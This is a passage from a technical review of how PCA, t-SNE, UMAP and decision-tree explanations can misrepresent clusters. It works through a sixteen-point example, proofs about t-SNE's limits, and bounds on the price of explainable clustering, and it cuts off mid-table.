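$$q_i = \sqrt{\frac{n_2}{n\,n_1}} \ \text{ in cluster 1}, \qquad q_i = -\sqrt{\frac{n_1}{n\,n_2}} \ \text{ in cluster 2}$$

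These numbers add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1. With m as the overall average, the between-cluster part of the squared distance is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i q_i\,(x_i - m) \Big\rVert^2$$

K-means with k = 2 looks for the partition that makes this quantity as large as possible. If we let the $q_i$ take any values that meet the two conditions on their sum and squares, the best $q_i$ are the points' positions on the first principal component, all scaled down by the same factor. So the first component is a continuous version of the k-means labels, and the sign of a point's position on it is an approximate guide to the point's cluster. For k clusters, the first k - 1 components play the same role.

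In the sixteen points, splitting the first component at zero gives the same two halves as k-means. An analyst who colours a PCA plot by k-means labels will therefore often see tidy, adjacent regions. This is weak evidence for the clusters, because the plot and the labels come from nearly the same criterion. In this example, both miss the rows.

The relaxed problem also gives a lower limit on the k-means cost. This limit is the total squared distance minus n times the sum of the first k - 1 eigenvalues. In the example it is 232 - 205.9 = 26.1, far below the true minimum of 85.5. On gene data and internet newsgroups, Ding and He found limits within 0.5% to 1.5% of the best values. Such a small gap is less impressive if the first k - 1 components hold little of the variance, because the limit and the best cost are then both close to the total.

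### At most three centres at equal distances

Even perfectly separated clusters may not fit in a plane. If two centres in a plane are at distance 1 from each other, a third centre at distance 1 from both can go in only two places. Those places are 1.73 apart, so a fourth centre cannot be at distance 1 from all the others. In general, k equidistant centres need k - 1 dimensions, where they form the corners of a simplex. A companion paper, *Cluster Structure of K-means Clustering* (Ding and He, 2004), uses the same figure to describe k-means clusters in component space.

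Four equidistant centres form a tetrahedron, and a two-dimensional plot of them depends heavily on the angle of view. One angle shows a square, with two pairs of centres at the right distance and four pairs at 71% of it. Another shows one centre in the middle of a triangle formed by the other three. A view along an edge puts two centres on the same spot. If the clusters are round and equally large, every angle preserves two thirds of the variance between centres, so small random variations in the sample determine which view PCA produces and whether two of the four clusters coincide. With ten equidistant centres, any plane keeps only 22% of the variance between them.

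The 63 tumours in the gene study belong to four known types, which overlap substantially in the ordinary PCA plot, especially Ewing's sarcoma and rhabdomyosarcoma. When Greenacre and colleagues fitted the plane to the averages of the four types instead, the types no longer overlapped, and the plot kept 75.6% of the variance between the averages.

That remedy is risky when the groups come from a clustering algorithm or are arbitrary. Suppose we randomly divide 32 cases with 2,308 independent, standard normal features into two groups of 16. The group averages will be about 17 apart, while the standard deviation within each group along the line between them will be only about 1. A plot fitted to the averages would therefore show two widely separated but meaningless groups.

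### What a reader can check

**Share of variance.** Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common but subjective cut-off for how many components to keep. No cut-off shows whether a plot separates clusters. The plot that mixed the two rows held 91% of the variance, while the plot with three clear clouds held only 12.5%. Greenacre and colleagues point out that a low share of the variance may contain the only signal in noisy data. The share measures how well the plot preserves distances overall, so clusters that overlap in a plot with a low share may still be far apart in the full data.

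A reader needs the **loadings** to tell what each axis means and which features the plot mostly leaves out. The sign of a whole component is arbitrary, so left and right may swap between programs. One unit should have the same length on both axes, or the plot will distort distances.

**Further components.** Plotting the third and fourth components takes almost no effort and may reveal groups that the usual plot hides. A study of language models illustrates what can go wrong without this check. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Their evidence was a PCA plot of embeddings, the long lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent text.

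Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 12 topics. The first two components held only 25% to 41% of the variance, and reaching 90% took 60 to 110 components. Three clustering methods applied to the embeddings themselves, rather than the plot, found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic. That range is too wide to settle the number of clusters, but none of the methods chose two. Labels that a language model assigned from the text alone are stronger evidence against the claim that there are two clusters. Of the answers about time, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% used a weaver, fewer than used a sculptor or a pickpocket. The low share of variance is weaker evidence, since it counts only against tight clusters.

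**Rescaling.** Without scaling, the feature with the largest variance dominates the first component, as it does the distances in clustering. Scaling fixes this but can also hide clusters. Suppose one feature separates two equal groups, with averages of -5 and 5 and a standard deviation of 1 in each, and twenty other features are independent noise with standard deviation 1. Without scaling, the first component is the separating feature, with 57% of the variance. After scaling, all 21 features are uncorrelated with variance 1, so PCA no longer favours the separating feature and the groups can disappear from the plot. Analysts should therefore draw the plot with and without scaling and report whether the clusters appear in both.

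## Theory: what t-SNE and UMAP plots keep and discard

Unlike PCA, neighbour embeddings such as t-SNE and UMAP can widen the gap between two clusters. They move each point in the plane until it is close to its nearest neighbours in the data, so they can separate more than three equidistant clusters even though a plane can hold only three equidistant centres. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) gives an example with ten equidistant clusters of 100 points each, which t-SNE separates and PCA does not. As a result, distances in the plot have little connection with distances in the data.

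### How t-SNE places the points

The method, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced, turns distances into probabilities twice, once in the data and once in the plot. It then moves the points in the plot until the two sets of probabilities are as similar as it can make them. In the data, each point i divides a probability of 1 among the other points, and nearer points get more:

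$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The analyst chooses a single number, the perplexity, and the program adjusts each width until the point effectively has that many neighbours. The perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of the point's probabilities, so a point that spreads its probability evenly over 30 others has a perplexity of 30. Typical perplexities are between 5 and 50. Widths are small in dense regions and large in sparse ones.

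In the sixteen-point example, a perplexity of about 2.9 gives the point (3, 3) a width of 1. Its two nearest neighbours in row A then get 46% of the probability each, and row B gets 4% in total. With a perplexity of 5.5, row B gets 17%. K-means splits both rows and the first principal component mixes them, but these probabilities link each point mostly to its own row. At a perplexity of 15 or more, all the probabilities become equal, because each point has only 15 others. Li and Mossel proved that the best plot then puts every point on the same spot.

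Next, the program averages the two directions for each pair, so that with n points

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

In the plot, where point i has position $y_i$, a different formula turns distances into probabilities:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The value of this formula falls much more slowly with distance. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room for points at moderate distances. Doubling the radius around a point gives four times as much room in a plane but 1,024 times in ten dimensions. If the same formula were used for the original data and the plot, many weak attractions would pull the points together in the middle and close the gaps between clusters.

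The slower formula stretches moderate distances. Suppose a pair of points is d apart in the data, and both points have width σ. For the pair to be as likely in the plot, compared with a pair of identical points, as it is in the data, its distance in the plot must be

$$\sqrt{\exp(d^2 / 2\sigma^2) - 1}$$

Data distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 widths become 0.8, 2.5, 9.4 and 54.6. Real plots are less extreme because no arrangement in a plane can match the distances for every pair of points, but the tendency is always towards wider gaps.

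The program measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This sum is zero if the two sets agree and positive otherwise, and it penalizes some errors much more than others. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.0001, meaning close neighbours drawn far apart, adds 0.046 to the sum. If we swap the two values, so that distant points are drawn close together, the pair's own term is a hundred times smaller in magnitude. The main penalty is then indirect, because the pair uses up probability that other pairs need. So t-SNE favours keeping near neighbours together over keeping distant points apart.

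The program reduces the divergence by starting from a small random clump and moving the points in many small steps. Each pair acts like a spring that pulls if p is larger than q and pushes if it is smaller. In the early steps, the program also multiplies every p by a constant, originally 4 and later 12 in the standard program. This phase, called early exaggeration, pulls neighbours into tight groups that can still move past one another. The result may not be the best possible arrangement, and another random start can give a different plot. In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) ran the standard program on points along a straight line in three dimensions and got a tangle.

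### Axes, sizes and gaps

The formulas use the data only through the distances between points. Rotating the data turns every feature into a mixture of the others but leaves the distances unchanged, so the plot stays the same. A t-SNE plot alone therefore contains no information about which features separate its groups. Its axes have no loadings, and the analyst can rotate or flip the plot freely. Colouring the points by the value of one feature adds information about that feature, but covering every gene in the childhood tumour data this way would take 2,308 plots.

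The size of a group in the plot is also a poor guide to the cluster's original width. Suppose two distant clusters have the same shape and number of points, but one is ten times as wide. The perplexity rule makes σ ten times as large in the wider cluster, so the neighbour probabilities are practically the same in both and the two groups come out about equally big. The distance between groups is unreliable too, because p is almost zero for pairs that span two distant clusters, whether the centres are 50 widths apart or 500.

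Unlike centroids and PCA loadings, the plot also gives no rule for new cases, because the program only returns positions for the points it was run on. Van der Maaten and Hinton left a version that handles new points to future work.

### How UMAP differs

UMAP also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart, but it begins with a list of each point's k nearest neighbours and ignores all other pairs. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, describe the steps. With $d_{ij}$ as the distance from point i to its neighbour j, and $d_{i1}$ as the distance to its nearest neighbour, the similarity is

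$$\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij} - d_{i1}}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

UMAP gives each point's nearest neighbour a similarity of 1 and picks σᵢ so that the similarities to the point's k nearest neighbours add up to log₂ k. It then combines the two similarities for each pair, one measured from each point, and arranges the points so that similarities in the plot match those in the data. In theory, every dissimilar pair repels with almost full strength. But computing all those pairs would take too long, so for each pair it pulls together, UMAP pushes away only a few randomly chosen points.

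Damrich and Hamprecht showed that this shortcut changes the goal of the optimization. With 100,000 points, 15 neighbours each and 5 random points per pull, the average repulsion between two points has a weight of about 0.0002, whereas the published formula gives almost 1. Because repulsion is so weak, the exact similarities hardly matter, and the plot mostly reflects which points are on each other's neighbour lists. When they inverted the similarities in data on worm cells, so that nearer neighbours counted less, the plot looked much the same.

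They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points from a flat ring, which is already two-dimensional, and started it from the correct layout. UMAP still squeezed the ring's band into a thin line. Similarly, one type of worm cell formed almost a line in the UMAP plot but spread in two directions in a PCA plot. A thin strand in a UMAP plot is therefore weak evidence of a thin strand in the data.

### Guarantees for round, well-separated clusters

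The mathematical results in favour of t-SNE apply to the early exaggeration phase. Linderman and Steinerberger define a cluster as a set of points in which every pair has a p above a certain minimum, which depends on the size of the cluster and of the dataset. They proved that each such cluster shrinks exponentially fast in the plot until it reaches a small size. This final size is smaller when less of its points' probability goes to other clusters. The standard settings satisfy their conditions up to roughly 20,000 points. Their proof doesn't rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot, although they argue that this is extremely unlikely from a random start.

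Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed this gap by following the centroids of the groups as well. In their definition, a plot fully shows the clusters if any two members of a group are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside it. They proved that t-SNE with early exaggeration very probably produces such a plot under these conditions:

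- Within a cluster, the squared distances are concentrated around one value, so the cluster is round.
- Squared distances between clusters exceed that value by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of points.
- No cluster is smaller than a tenth of the average size.

These conditions are weaker than they may look. For normally distributed clusters with 10,000 features and a standard deviation of 1, the members lie about 100 units from their centre, but the required distance between centres is only 10 units times a factor that grows slowly with the size of the data. Arora and colleagues also covered a case that no method based on centroids could handle, in which two round clusters share a centre and one is at least 1.5 times as wide as the other. They proved that t-SNE shows the inner cluster as a group, with few errors, but proved nothing about the outer one.

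The guarantee does not extend to long clusters. Among the sixteen points, squared distances within row A range from 2 to 98, while the closest points in different rows are at a squared distance of 8. Arora and colleagues note that a person may see two parallel lines as two clusters, but their definition excludes such clusters.

The proofs also differ from the software. Li and Mossel point out that the proofs multiply p by a number proportional to the size of the dataset, while programs use a constant such as 12. The proofs stop when early exaggeration ends, but in Li and Mossel's experiments the plot changed considerably after that point.

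Under all of these guarantees, if the clusters in the data are round and well separated, the plot shows them. An analyst who sees groups in a plot needs the converse, that those groups correspond to such clusters in the data, and this is false in general.

### The same plot from much weaker clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, traced the problem to a simple property of the probabilities. Take two clusters in which any two members are at squared distance 1 and any two points from different clusters are at squared distance 4. Now add 100 to every squared distance. One way is to give each point an extra feature of its own, equal to √50 for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ by √50 in two of the new features, which adds 50 + 50. Each term in the formula for the neighbour probabilities changes like this:

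$$\exp\left(-\frac{104}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{4}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{100}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The last factor is the same in every term, above and below the fraction line, so it cancels. Every neighbour probability is the same as before at any width, the perplexity rule picks the same widths, and t-SNE has exactly the same numbers to match. The clusters, however, are now much less distinct:

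| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within and between clusters | 1 and 4 | 101 and 104 |
| Distance within and between clusters | 1 and 2 | 10.05 and 10.20 |
| Silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.015 |
| Probability of a fellow member relative to an outsider, with σ = 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Bergam and colleagues proved that, for any dataset with a given partition and any factor ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is ε times the original and which has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. A possible plot is any arrangement the program could settle on. They also proved that some plots with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1. In their example, each half of the data appears as a single dot. The same results hold for two other common measures of cluster separation.

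They then built an "impostor" of a well-known single-cell dataset, which describes 2,638 blood cells by 50 numbers each. They shrank all the squared distances until even the largest was tiny, added 1 to each, and computed points with those squared distances. Like adding a constant, shrinking the distances doesn't affect t-SNE, because the widths shrink by the same factor. The t-SNE plots of the real and impostor data were almost impossible to tell apart, although the clusters in the impostor were far less separated. UMAP also gave similar plots for the two datasets, but with the clusters in different positions.

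Adding a constant preserves the order of the distances. Each cell in the impostor has the same nearest neighbour, second-nearest neighbour and so on as in the real data, and a tree of successive merges has the same structure. In the small example, every point is still closer to all its fellow members than to any outsider, so the two groups remain. The plot cannot show whether an outsider is twice as far away as a fellow member or only 1.5% farther.

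Linderman and Steinerberger had concluded that the data contain at least as many clusters as there are separate groups in a strongly exaggerated plot. The two results are compatible because Linderman and Steinerberger define clusters by the probabilities, which are identical in the real data and the impostor.

Ignoring a constant can also be an advantage. In the earlier example of three round clusters with 100 features, most of the distance between any two points comes from noise and is about the same for every pair, and t-SNE discards this shared part. Bergam and colleagues drew two clusters from normal distributions with 250 to 4,000 features. As the number of features grew, the distances became more alike, but the plot hardly changed. Whether t-SNE exaggerates the clusters or filters out noise depends on whether the shared distance matters to the analyst, which the plot doesn't show.

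Many analysts run PCA first and give t-SNE only the leading components. The exact equality then no longer holds, because PCA removes part of the added distance. Even after this step, Bergam and colleagues found series of datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

### When all distances are nearly equal

The same property makes t-SNE unstable. Shrinking the squared distances and adding a constant doesn't change the possible plots, so any dataset can be turned into one with nearly equal distances that produces the same plots. Any two plots that t-SNE can produce with the same number of points, however different they look, can therefore come from two datasets whose squared distances agree to within 1%, or any smaller margin. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 equidistant points. Changing the squared distances by at most 1% produced strikingly different pictures.

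The perplexity rule explains how such small differences can matter. Suppose two points lie at squared distances of 1.00 and 1.01 from a third. With a width of 1, the two get almost the same probability. To give each point only 30 effective neighbours among 200, for example, the program has to reduce the width. At a width of 0.05, the closer point gets 7.4 times the probability of the other. Li and Mossel studied what happens without this rule. With one fixed width for all points and data spread randomly over a sphere in very many dimensions, the best plot squeezes nearly all points into a tiny ball.

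This matters in practice because distances in data with many features tend to be similar. Bergam and colleagues chose their changes deliberately, so their pictures don't show how often chance differences produce false groups. But *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that users have seen t-SNE produce clusters that are not in the data and that its settings can strongly affect the plot.

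A plot can also show real groups but lose their internal structure. Li and Mossel drew 1,000 points from a sphere in 20 dimensions, keeping only those near two opposite ends. The t-SNE plot correctly showed the two ends as separate groups, but within each group, points that were neighbours in the plot were generally not neighbours in the data. A reader who looks for subtypes inside a group may be studying a meaningless arrangement.

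### One added point

Bergam and colleagues also found that adding a single point can make the clusters in a t-SNE plot disappear. They drew 400 points from two normal distributions with 2,000 features, and the t-SNE plot showed two clear groups. After they added one point at the overall mean, the groups disappeared, while the PCA plot barely changed.

As in the earlier cluster with 100 features, the mean is closer to each point than the points are to one another, so the new point becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly all the others and receives a large share of their probability. At a perplexity of 1 it receives all of it, because only each point's nearest neighbour then counts. For that case, they proved that the added point can make two datasets indistinguishable even if one has a silhouette score of 0.42 and the other has no clusters at all.

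The effect persisted with 5,000 points and the usual perplexities. A single point affected UMAP less, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably. Bergam and colleagues also tested 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, with each article represented by 1,024 numbers from a language model. They added 220 points, each halfway between a k-means centroid and the average of ten random articles. In the t-SNE plot, the articles' silhouette score by topic fell by about half.

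When data have many features, real measurements rarely fall near the mean, but analysts can put points there, for example by adding the average patient as a landmark before running t-SNE. Filling in missing values with averages also puts a record near the mean if most of its values were missing.

### Outliers

t-SNE pulls outliers towards the other points, so a plot can understate how isolated they are. For each point, t-SNE divides a total probability of 1 among the others. An outlier has the same total whether it is 10 or 10,000 units away, and the width of its Gaussian grows to match the distance. Van der Maaten and Hinton designed this so that the position of each outlier would be well determined. In the plot, however, the probabilities of a distant point shrink towards zero, and this mismatch pulls the point back towards the rest.

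Bergam and colleagues derived a limit from this. They measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty strip between it and the other points by the largest distance among those points, or by 1 if that distance is smaller. In any fully converged t-SNE plot with many points, this ratio is at most about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In their experiments the ratio rarely passed 0.2, and some outliers landed in the middle of the other points.

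One of these experiments used a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA separated most of the fraudulent records from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP tended to place outliers deeper inside the clusters than t-SNE did. Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the news articles did not degrade the topic groups in the t-SNE plot, but the reader cannot see that the outliers exist.

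### Neighbours that do not fit in a plane

The impostor data have the same ranking of neighbours as the real data, but a two-dimensional plot cannot fully preserve even that ranking. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies this limit for every method, not just t-SNE. In the paper's definition, a plot preserves a list of neighbouring pairs if, for some radius r, all pairs on the list are less than r apart and all other pairs are at least r apart.

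A two-dimensional plot cannot correctly show a point with six neighbours that are not neighbours of one another. Seen from that point, at least two of the six are separated by an angle of 60 degrees or less. Since both are closer than r to the central point, they are also closer than r to each other, so the plot wrongly shows them as neighbours. The point that Bergam and colleagues added at the mean had hundreds of such neighbours.

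Snoeck and colleagues proved that, for n points, all but a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the possible lists need at least about n/15 dimensions, so almost none can be drawn in the plane once there are about 50 points. Even if points that are not neighbours may come somewhat closer than r, and even in spaces more general than flat ones, the required number of dimensions grows with the logarithm of n for almost all lists. If those points may come as close as r/2, the formula rules out the plane only for tens of millions of points, although the true limit may be much lower.

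"Almost all" can mislead, because most of the possible lists resemble networks in which a coin toss decides every link. Real data are more orderly, and points along a curve, for example, can keep all their neighbours in a plot. But the result also extends beyond such random networks, because the required dimension still grows almost as fast as the logarithm of n when every point has the same small number of neighbours.

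Clusters in the data reduce the dimension needed to preserve neighbours only under some conditions. Snoeck and colleagues modelled clustered data as lists of neighbours in which two points are more likely to be neighbours if they share a cluster. If all members of a cluster are neighbours of one another and the plot may contain some overlap, the required dimension depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of points. If the plot must leave a clear margin between neighbours and other pairs, the required dimension again grows with the logarithm of n, however distinct the clusters are. This is consistent with the guarantee of Arora and colleagues, which covers which cluster each point belongs to but not which points are neighbours within a cluster. How many neighbourhoods a plot can preserve if it may get some wrong is still an open question in theory. For a given dataset, an analyst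 can measure this by comparing each point's nearest neighbours in the data and in the plot.

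## Theory: what a decision tree fitted to cluster labels keeps and discards

Unlike a t-SNE or UMAP plot, a decision tree describes clusters using the original features and gives a rule for new cases. Bertsimas and colleagues object only that the clusters are chosen without regard to whether a tree can describe them. Since 2020, computer scientists have proved bounds on how much the clustering objective can worsen when every cluster has to be a leaf of a small tree.

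### How programs grow the tree

The program that trains a post-hoc tree on the cluster labels usually works greedily. It tries every feature and every threshold, picks the cut that leaves the two sides as pure as possible, and repeats this on each side. One common measure of purity is the Gini impurity. If a share $p_j$ of the points in a group belongs to cluster j, the impurity is

$$1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

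A group's impurity is the chance that two random draws from it have different labels. It is 0 for a group from a single cluster and 0.5 for an even mix of two. For each possible cut, the program averages the impurity of the two sides, weighted by their numbers of points, and it takes the cut with the lowest average. It stops when every leaf is pure or when the tree reaches the analyst's size limit. The natural limit is k leaves, one for each of the k clusters.

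### The two rows

In the sixteen-point example, the best single cut misplaces four points. A cut on the first feature is useless, because both rows have the values 0 to 7 there. On the second feature, any threshold from 3.5 to 7.5 gives four errors. For example, a threshold of 3.5 puts (4, 4), (5, 5), (6, 6) and (7, 7) with row B. The best cut matches 75% of the cluster labels, the same as the nearest-centroid rule.

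A third leaf doesn't help. With three leaves, one of the rows, say row A, has at most one leaf to itself. A box that contains m consecutive points of row A also contains m - 4 points of row B when m is above 4. Beyond that, adding a point of A to the leaf also adds a point of B, so at least four errors remain. An analyst who adds leaves one at a time and stops when agreement no longer improves would therefore stop at 75%.

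With four leaves the tree is exact. The greedy program finds this one:

1. If the second feature is below 3.5, the point is in row A.
2. Otherwise, if the second feature is above 7.5, it is in row B.
3. Otherwise, it is in row B if the first feature is below 3.5, and in row A if not.

A more balanced tree splits on the first feature and then compares the second with 3.5 or 7.5, depending on the branch, so every point needs only two tests. The first split is useful only in combination with the next one. On its own it leaves an even mix of A and B on both sides and doesn't improve purity, so the greedy algorithm can't find this tree.

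A single slanted rule, whether the second feature minus the first is above 2, also separates the rows exactly. The four-leaf tree has to approximate this slanted border with steps. Longer rows would need more steps, but the slanted rule would stay the same.

### What an accurate tree leaves out

Even when a tree matches the cluster labels perfectly, it shows the boundaries between clusters but not where the members lie within them. If one cluster is aged 20 to 30 and the other 60 to 70, any threshold between 30 and 60 fits the labels equally well, and programs usually report the midpoint, 45. Readers could easily take 45 for a medically meaningful age, although no patient is near it.

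The leaves also extend to regions with no data. In the four-leaf tree, the point (50, 0) lands in row A, although the nearest member of that row is more than 43 units away. Such a tree has no leaf for points that belong to no cluster. Listing the average and range of each feature for every leaf fixes much of this and requires only a small table.

A tree also leaves out features that would add little to the splits it already has. Suppose two clusters of 100 patients differ on two related blood tests, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a cluster and averages 3 apart. The best cut on either test misplaces about 13 of the 200 patients. The program picks whichever test gives slightly purer sides in this sample, and after that split the other test may add too little to appear in the tree. A tree fitted to the same kinds of patients at a second hospital could use the other test instead.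 A table of centroids would show large differences in both.

The sixteen points, whose two features have a correlation of 0.75, show the same problem without any randomness. When a program fits one cut to the two halves that k-means returns, four cuts tie for the best purity: the first feature below 2.5 or below 4.5, and the second feature below 4.5 or below 6.5. The explanation therefore depends on how the program breaks ties. An analyst can check for this by refitting the tree on random subsamples, or by removing the chosen feature and seeing how much agreement falls.

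A good fit also does not show that the clusters exist. For example, k-means splits an evenly filled square into two halves, and a single cut reproduces them perfectly.

### A greedy tree with unbounded cost

*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) constructs a dataset on which the greedy procedure performs badly. It has 500 points packed tightly around (-2, 0), another 500 around (2, 0), and two points above them at (-2, v) and (2, v). For large v, the best three clusters are the two dense groups and the distant pair. A threshold tree can produce these clusters exactly by cutting horizontally below the pair, then vertically between the dense groups.

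The greedy program cuts vertically first. This leaves 501 points on each side, only one of them distant, so the average impurity falls to about 0.004. The horizontal cut would leave an even mix of 1,000 points below it and an impurity of about 0.5. But the vertical cut separates the two distant points, and with three leaves the program can isolate only one of them. The other shares a leaf with 500 points around a dense centre. With v = 1,000, that leaf alone has a k-means cost of about 998,000, while the distant pair in its own cluster would have a cost of 8. The ratio grows without limit as v increases.

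*SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) explains the failure in terms of pairs of points. Purity rewards a cut for separating points from different clusters but doesn't penalise it for separating points from the same cluster. The vertical cut separates 251,000 pairs from different clusters, and the horizontal cut only 2,000. The vertical cut also breaks up the distant pair, but this hardly affects its score.

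This greedy tree misclassifies one of 1,002 points, so its agreement with the cluster labels is 99.9%, which would satisfy an analyst who checked nothing else. The tree may describe the data well if the distant pair are data-entry errors, but if they are two cases of a rare disease, it has put one of them in a common group.

### Cutting between the centres

Dasgupta and colleagues proposed a different criterion, which they call Iterative Mistake Minimization. It works from the cluster centres:

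1. Take the k centres from a standard clustering and label each point with its nearest centre.
2. Consider every cut that has at least one centre on each side. For each, count the points that fall on a different side from their own centre.
3. Make the cut with the fewest such points. Leave the separated points out of all later counts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side until every region contains exactly one centre.

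The resulting tree has k leaves, and each separated point joins the cluster of the leaf it falls into. In the three-cluster example, the centre of the distant pair is at (0, v), so any vertical cut separates one of the pair from its centre, while the horizontal cut separates no point from its centre. The algorithm therefore makes the horizontal cut first and finds the exact tree.

A tree with only k leaves can still be deep. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with k - 1 features and k points: one point has 0 for every feature, and each of the others has a 1 for a different feature and 0 for the rest. Each cut can split off only one point. With ten clusters, the tree is therefore a chain of nine questions, and two of the points go through all nine. A shallower tree must put two points in the same cluster, which makes the cost positive when the best possible cost is zero. According to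 *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024), later work by Deng and colleagues confirmed that reducing the depth is impossible in general for both k-means and k-medians.

The algorithm needs centres, so it suits k-means better than single-link clustering or DBSCAN. Argov and Wagner's method accepts any partition. It links every pair of points that share a cluster, then looks for a cut that breaks few links relative to the number on each side. Unlike the purity criterion, this penalises splitting a cluster. They note that the method has no worst-case bound on cost because it isn't tied to one clustering objective.

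### The price of explainability

The price of explainability is the factor by which the objective function must increase, in the worst case, if the clusters have to be the k leaves of a threshold tree. *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems* (Laber and Murtinho, 2021) describes it as the unavoidable loss in the objective function. Researchers have computed it for k-means and k-medians. The k-medians objective sums the absolute differences between each point's features and those of its centre, without squaring them, so the best centre has the median of each feature instead of the average.

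For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a single cut can always achieve an objective value of at most 2 times the optimum for k-medians and at most 4 times for k-means. In the k-medians proof, let t be the number of points that the best cut misplaces, and D the distance between the two optimal centres.

1. Sending a misplaced point to the other centre adds at most D to its cost. The cut therefore costs at most the optimum plus tD.
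2. On every feature, every cut misplaces at least t points. This forces t separate pairs, one point from each cluster, that are in the wrong order: the point from the cluster with the higher centre has the lower value, or the same one.
3. In such a pair, the two points' distances to their own centres add up to at least the gap between the centres on that feature. Summing over pairs and features shows that the optimum is at least tD.

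The cut therefore gives a k-medians objective at most twice the optimum, which is close to the best possible bound. Suppose one cluster has d points in d dimensions, each with a 0 on a different feature and a 1 on all the others, and the second cluster has their negatives. Any cut puts at least one point in the wrong cluster, far from that cluster's centre. With 20 features, the objective after the cut is at least 1.95 times the optimum for k-medians and 2.7 times for k-means.

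For larger k, the guarantee of the mistake-minimising algorithm depends on the depth H of its tree, the number of questions on the longest path. The tree's cost is at most 2H + 1 times that of the original centres for k-medians and 8Hk + 2 times for k-means. With ten clusters, these factors are 9 and 322 at depth 4, and 19 and 722 at depth 9. H can be as large as k - 1, so in the worst case the bounds grow like k for k-medians and k² for k-means.

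Dasgupta and colleagues also proved that the cost must sometimes rise by a factor that grows with log k, even if the clusters are very far apart compared with their size. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) sketches a simple version of the argument. The centres are k random corners of a d-dimensional cube, and each is surrounded by d points, one for each feature, that differ from it only in that feature. Every point is at distance 1 from its centre, so the total k-medians cost is dk. Two centres differ in about half of the features, so they are about d/2 apart. Each cut separates one point from every centre in the region being split, and that point ends up about d/2 from its new centre. To separate all k centres, the tree must put each one through at least log₂ k cuts on average, so the total cost is at least about (dk/2) log₂ k. With 1,024 clusters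 and 10,000 features, that is about five times the optimum.

**Random cuts.** The next improvement came from three research groups independently, and it is surprisingly simple: choose cuts at random among those that separate centres. Makarychev and Shan (2021), in *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means*, used a refined version of this idea to bring the bound for k-medians down from k to about ln k · ln ln k. Gupta and colleagues then analysed the plain version, which picks uniformly among all the cuts that separate centres, and proved that its expected cost is at most

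$$1 + H_{k-1} = 1 + 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{k-1}$$

times that of the original clustering. Here $H_{k-1}$ is a harmonic number and has nothing to do with the depth H. The factor is 2 for two clusters, 2.5 for three, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred. Since the average over random trees meets the bound, at least one tree does.

The harmonic number comes from a worst case that we can work out by hand. Suppose a point is at distance 1 from its own centre, and the other k - 1 centres are all at a large distance D from it, each along a different feature. A random cut removes a centre from the point's region with a probability proportional to that centre's distance from the point. While j distant centres remain, the next cut has a chance of about 1/(jD) of removing the point's own centre, which would leave the point assigned to a centre about D away. The expected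 extra distance is D times the sum of 1/(jD) for j from 1 to k - 1, which is the harmonic number. The hard part of the proof was to show that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

Gupta and colleagues also found datasets on which every threshold tree has a clustering cost about ln k times the optimum, so no algorithm can do much better. However, the random procedure is less attractive as an explanation because it uses only the centres, not the points, and two runs on the same clusters can select different features.

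The price of explainability is higher for k-means because it uses squared distances. Suppose ten centres lie in a row, 1 apart. Sending a point from one end to the other gives a squared distance of 9² = 81, while the squares of the nine gaps add up to only 9. According to *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees*, Gamlath and colleagues proved that the price for k-means is at least proportional to the number of clusters k, and Gupta and colleagues proved that it is at most proportional to k ln ln k. Ignoring constants, these bounds differ by a factor of ln ln k, which reaches 2 only at about 1,600 clusters. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the price is proportional to k, matching the lower bound.

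The table shows how the bounds developed, leaving out constant factors except in the exact k-medians result. Here d is the number of features.

| | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| At most: Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020 | k | k² |
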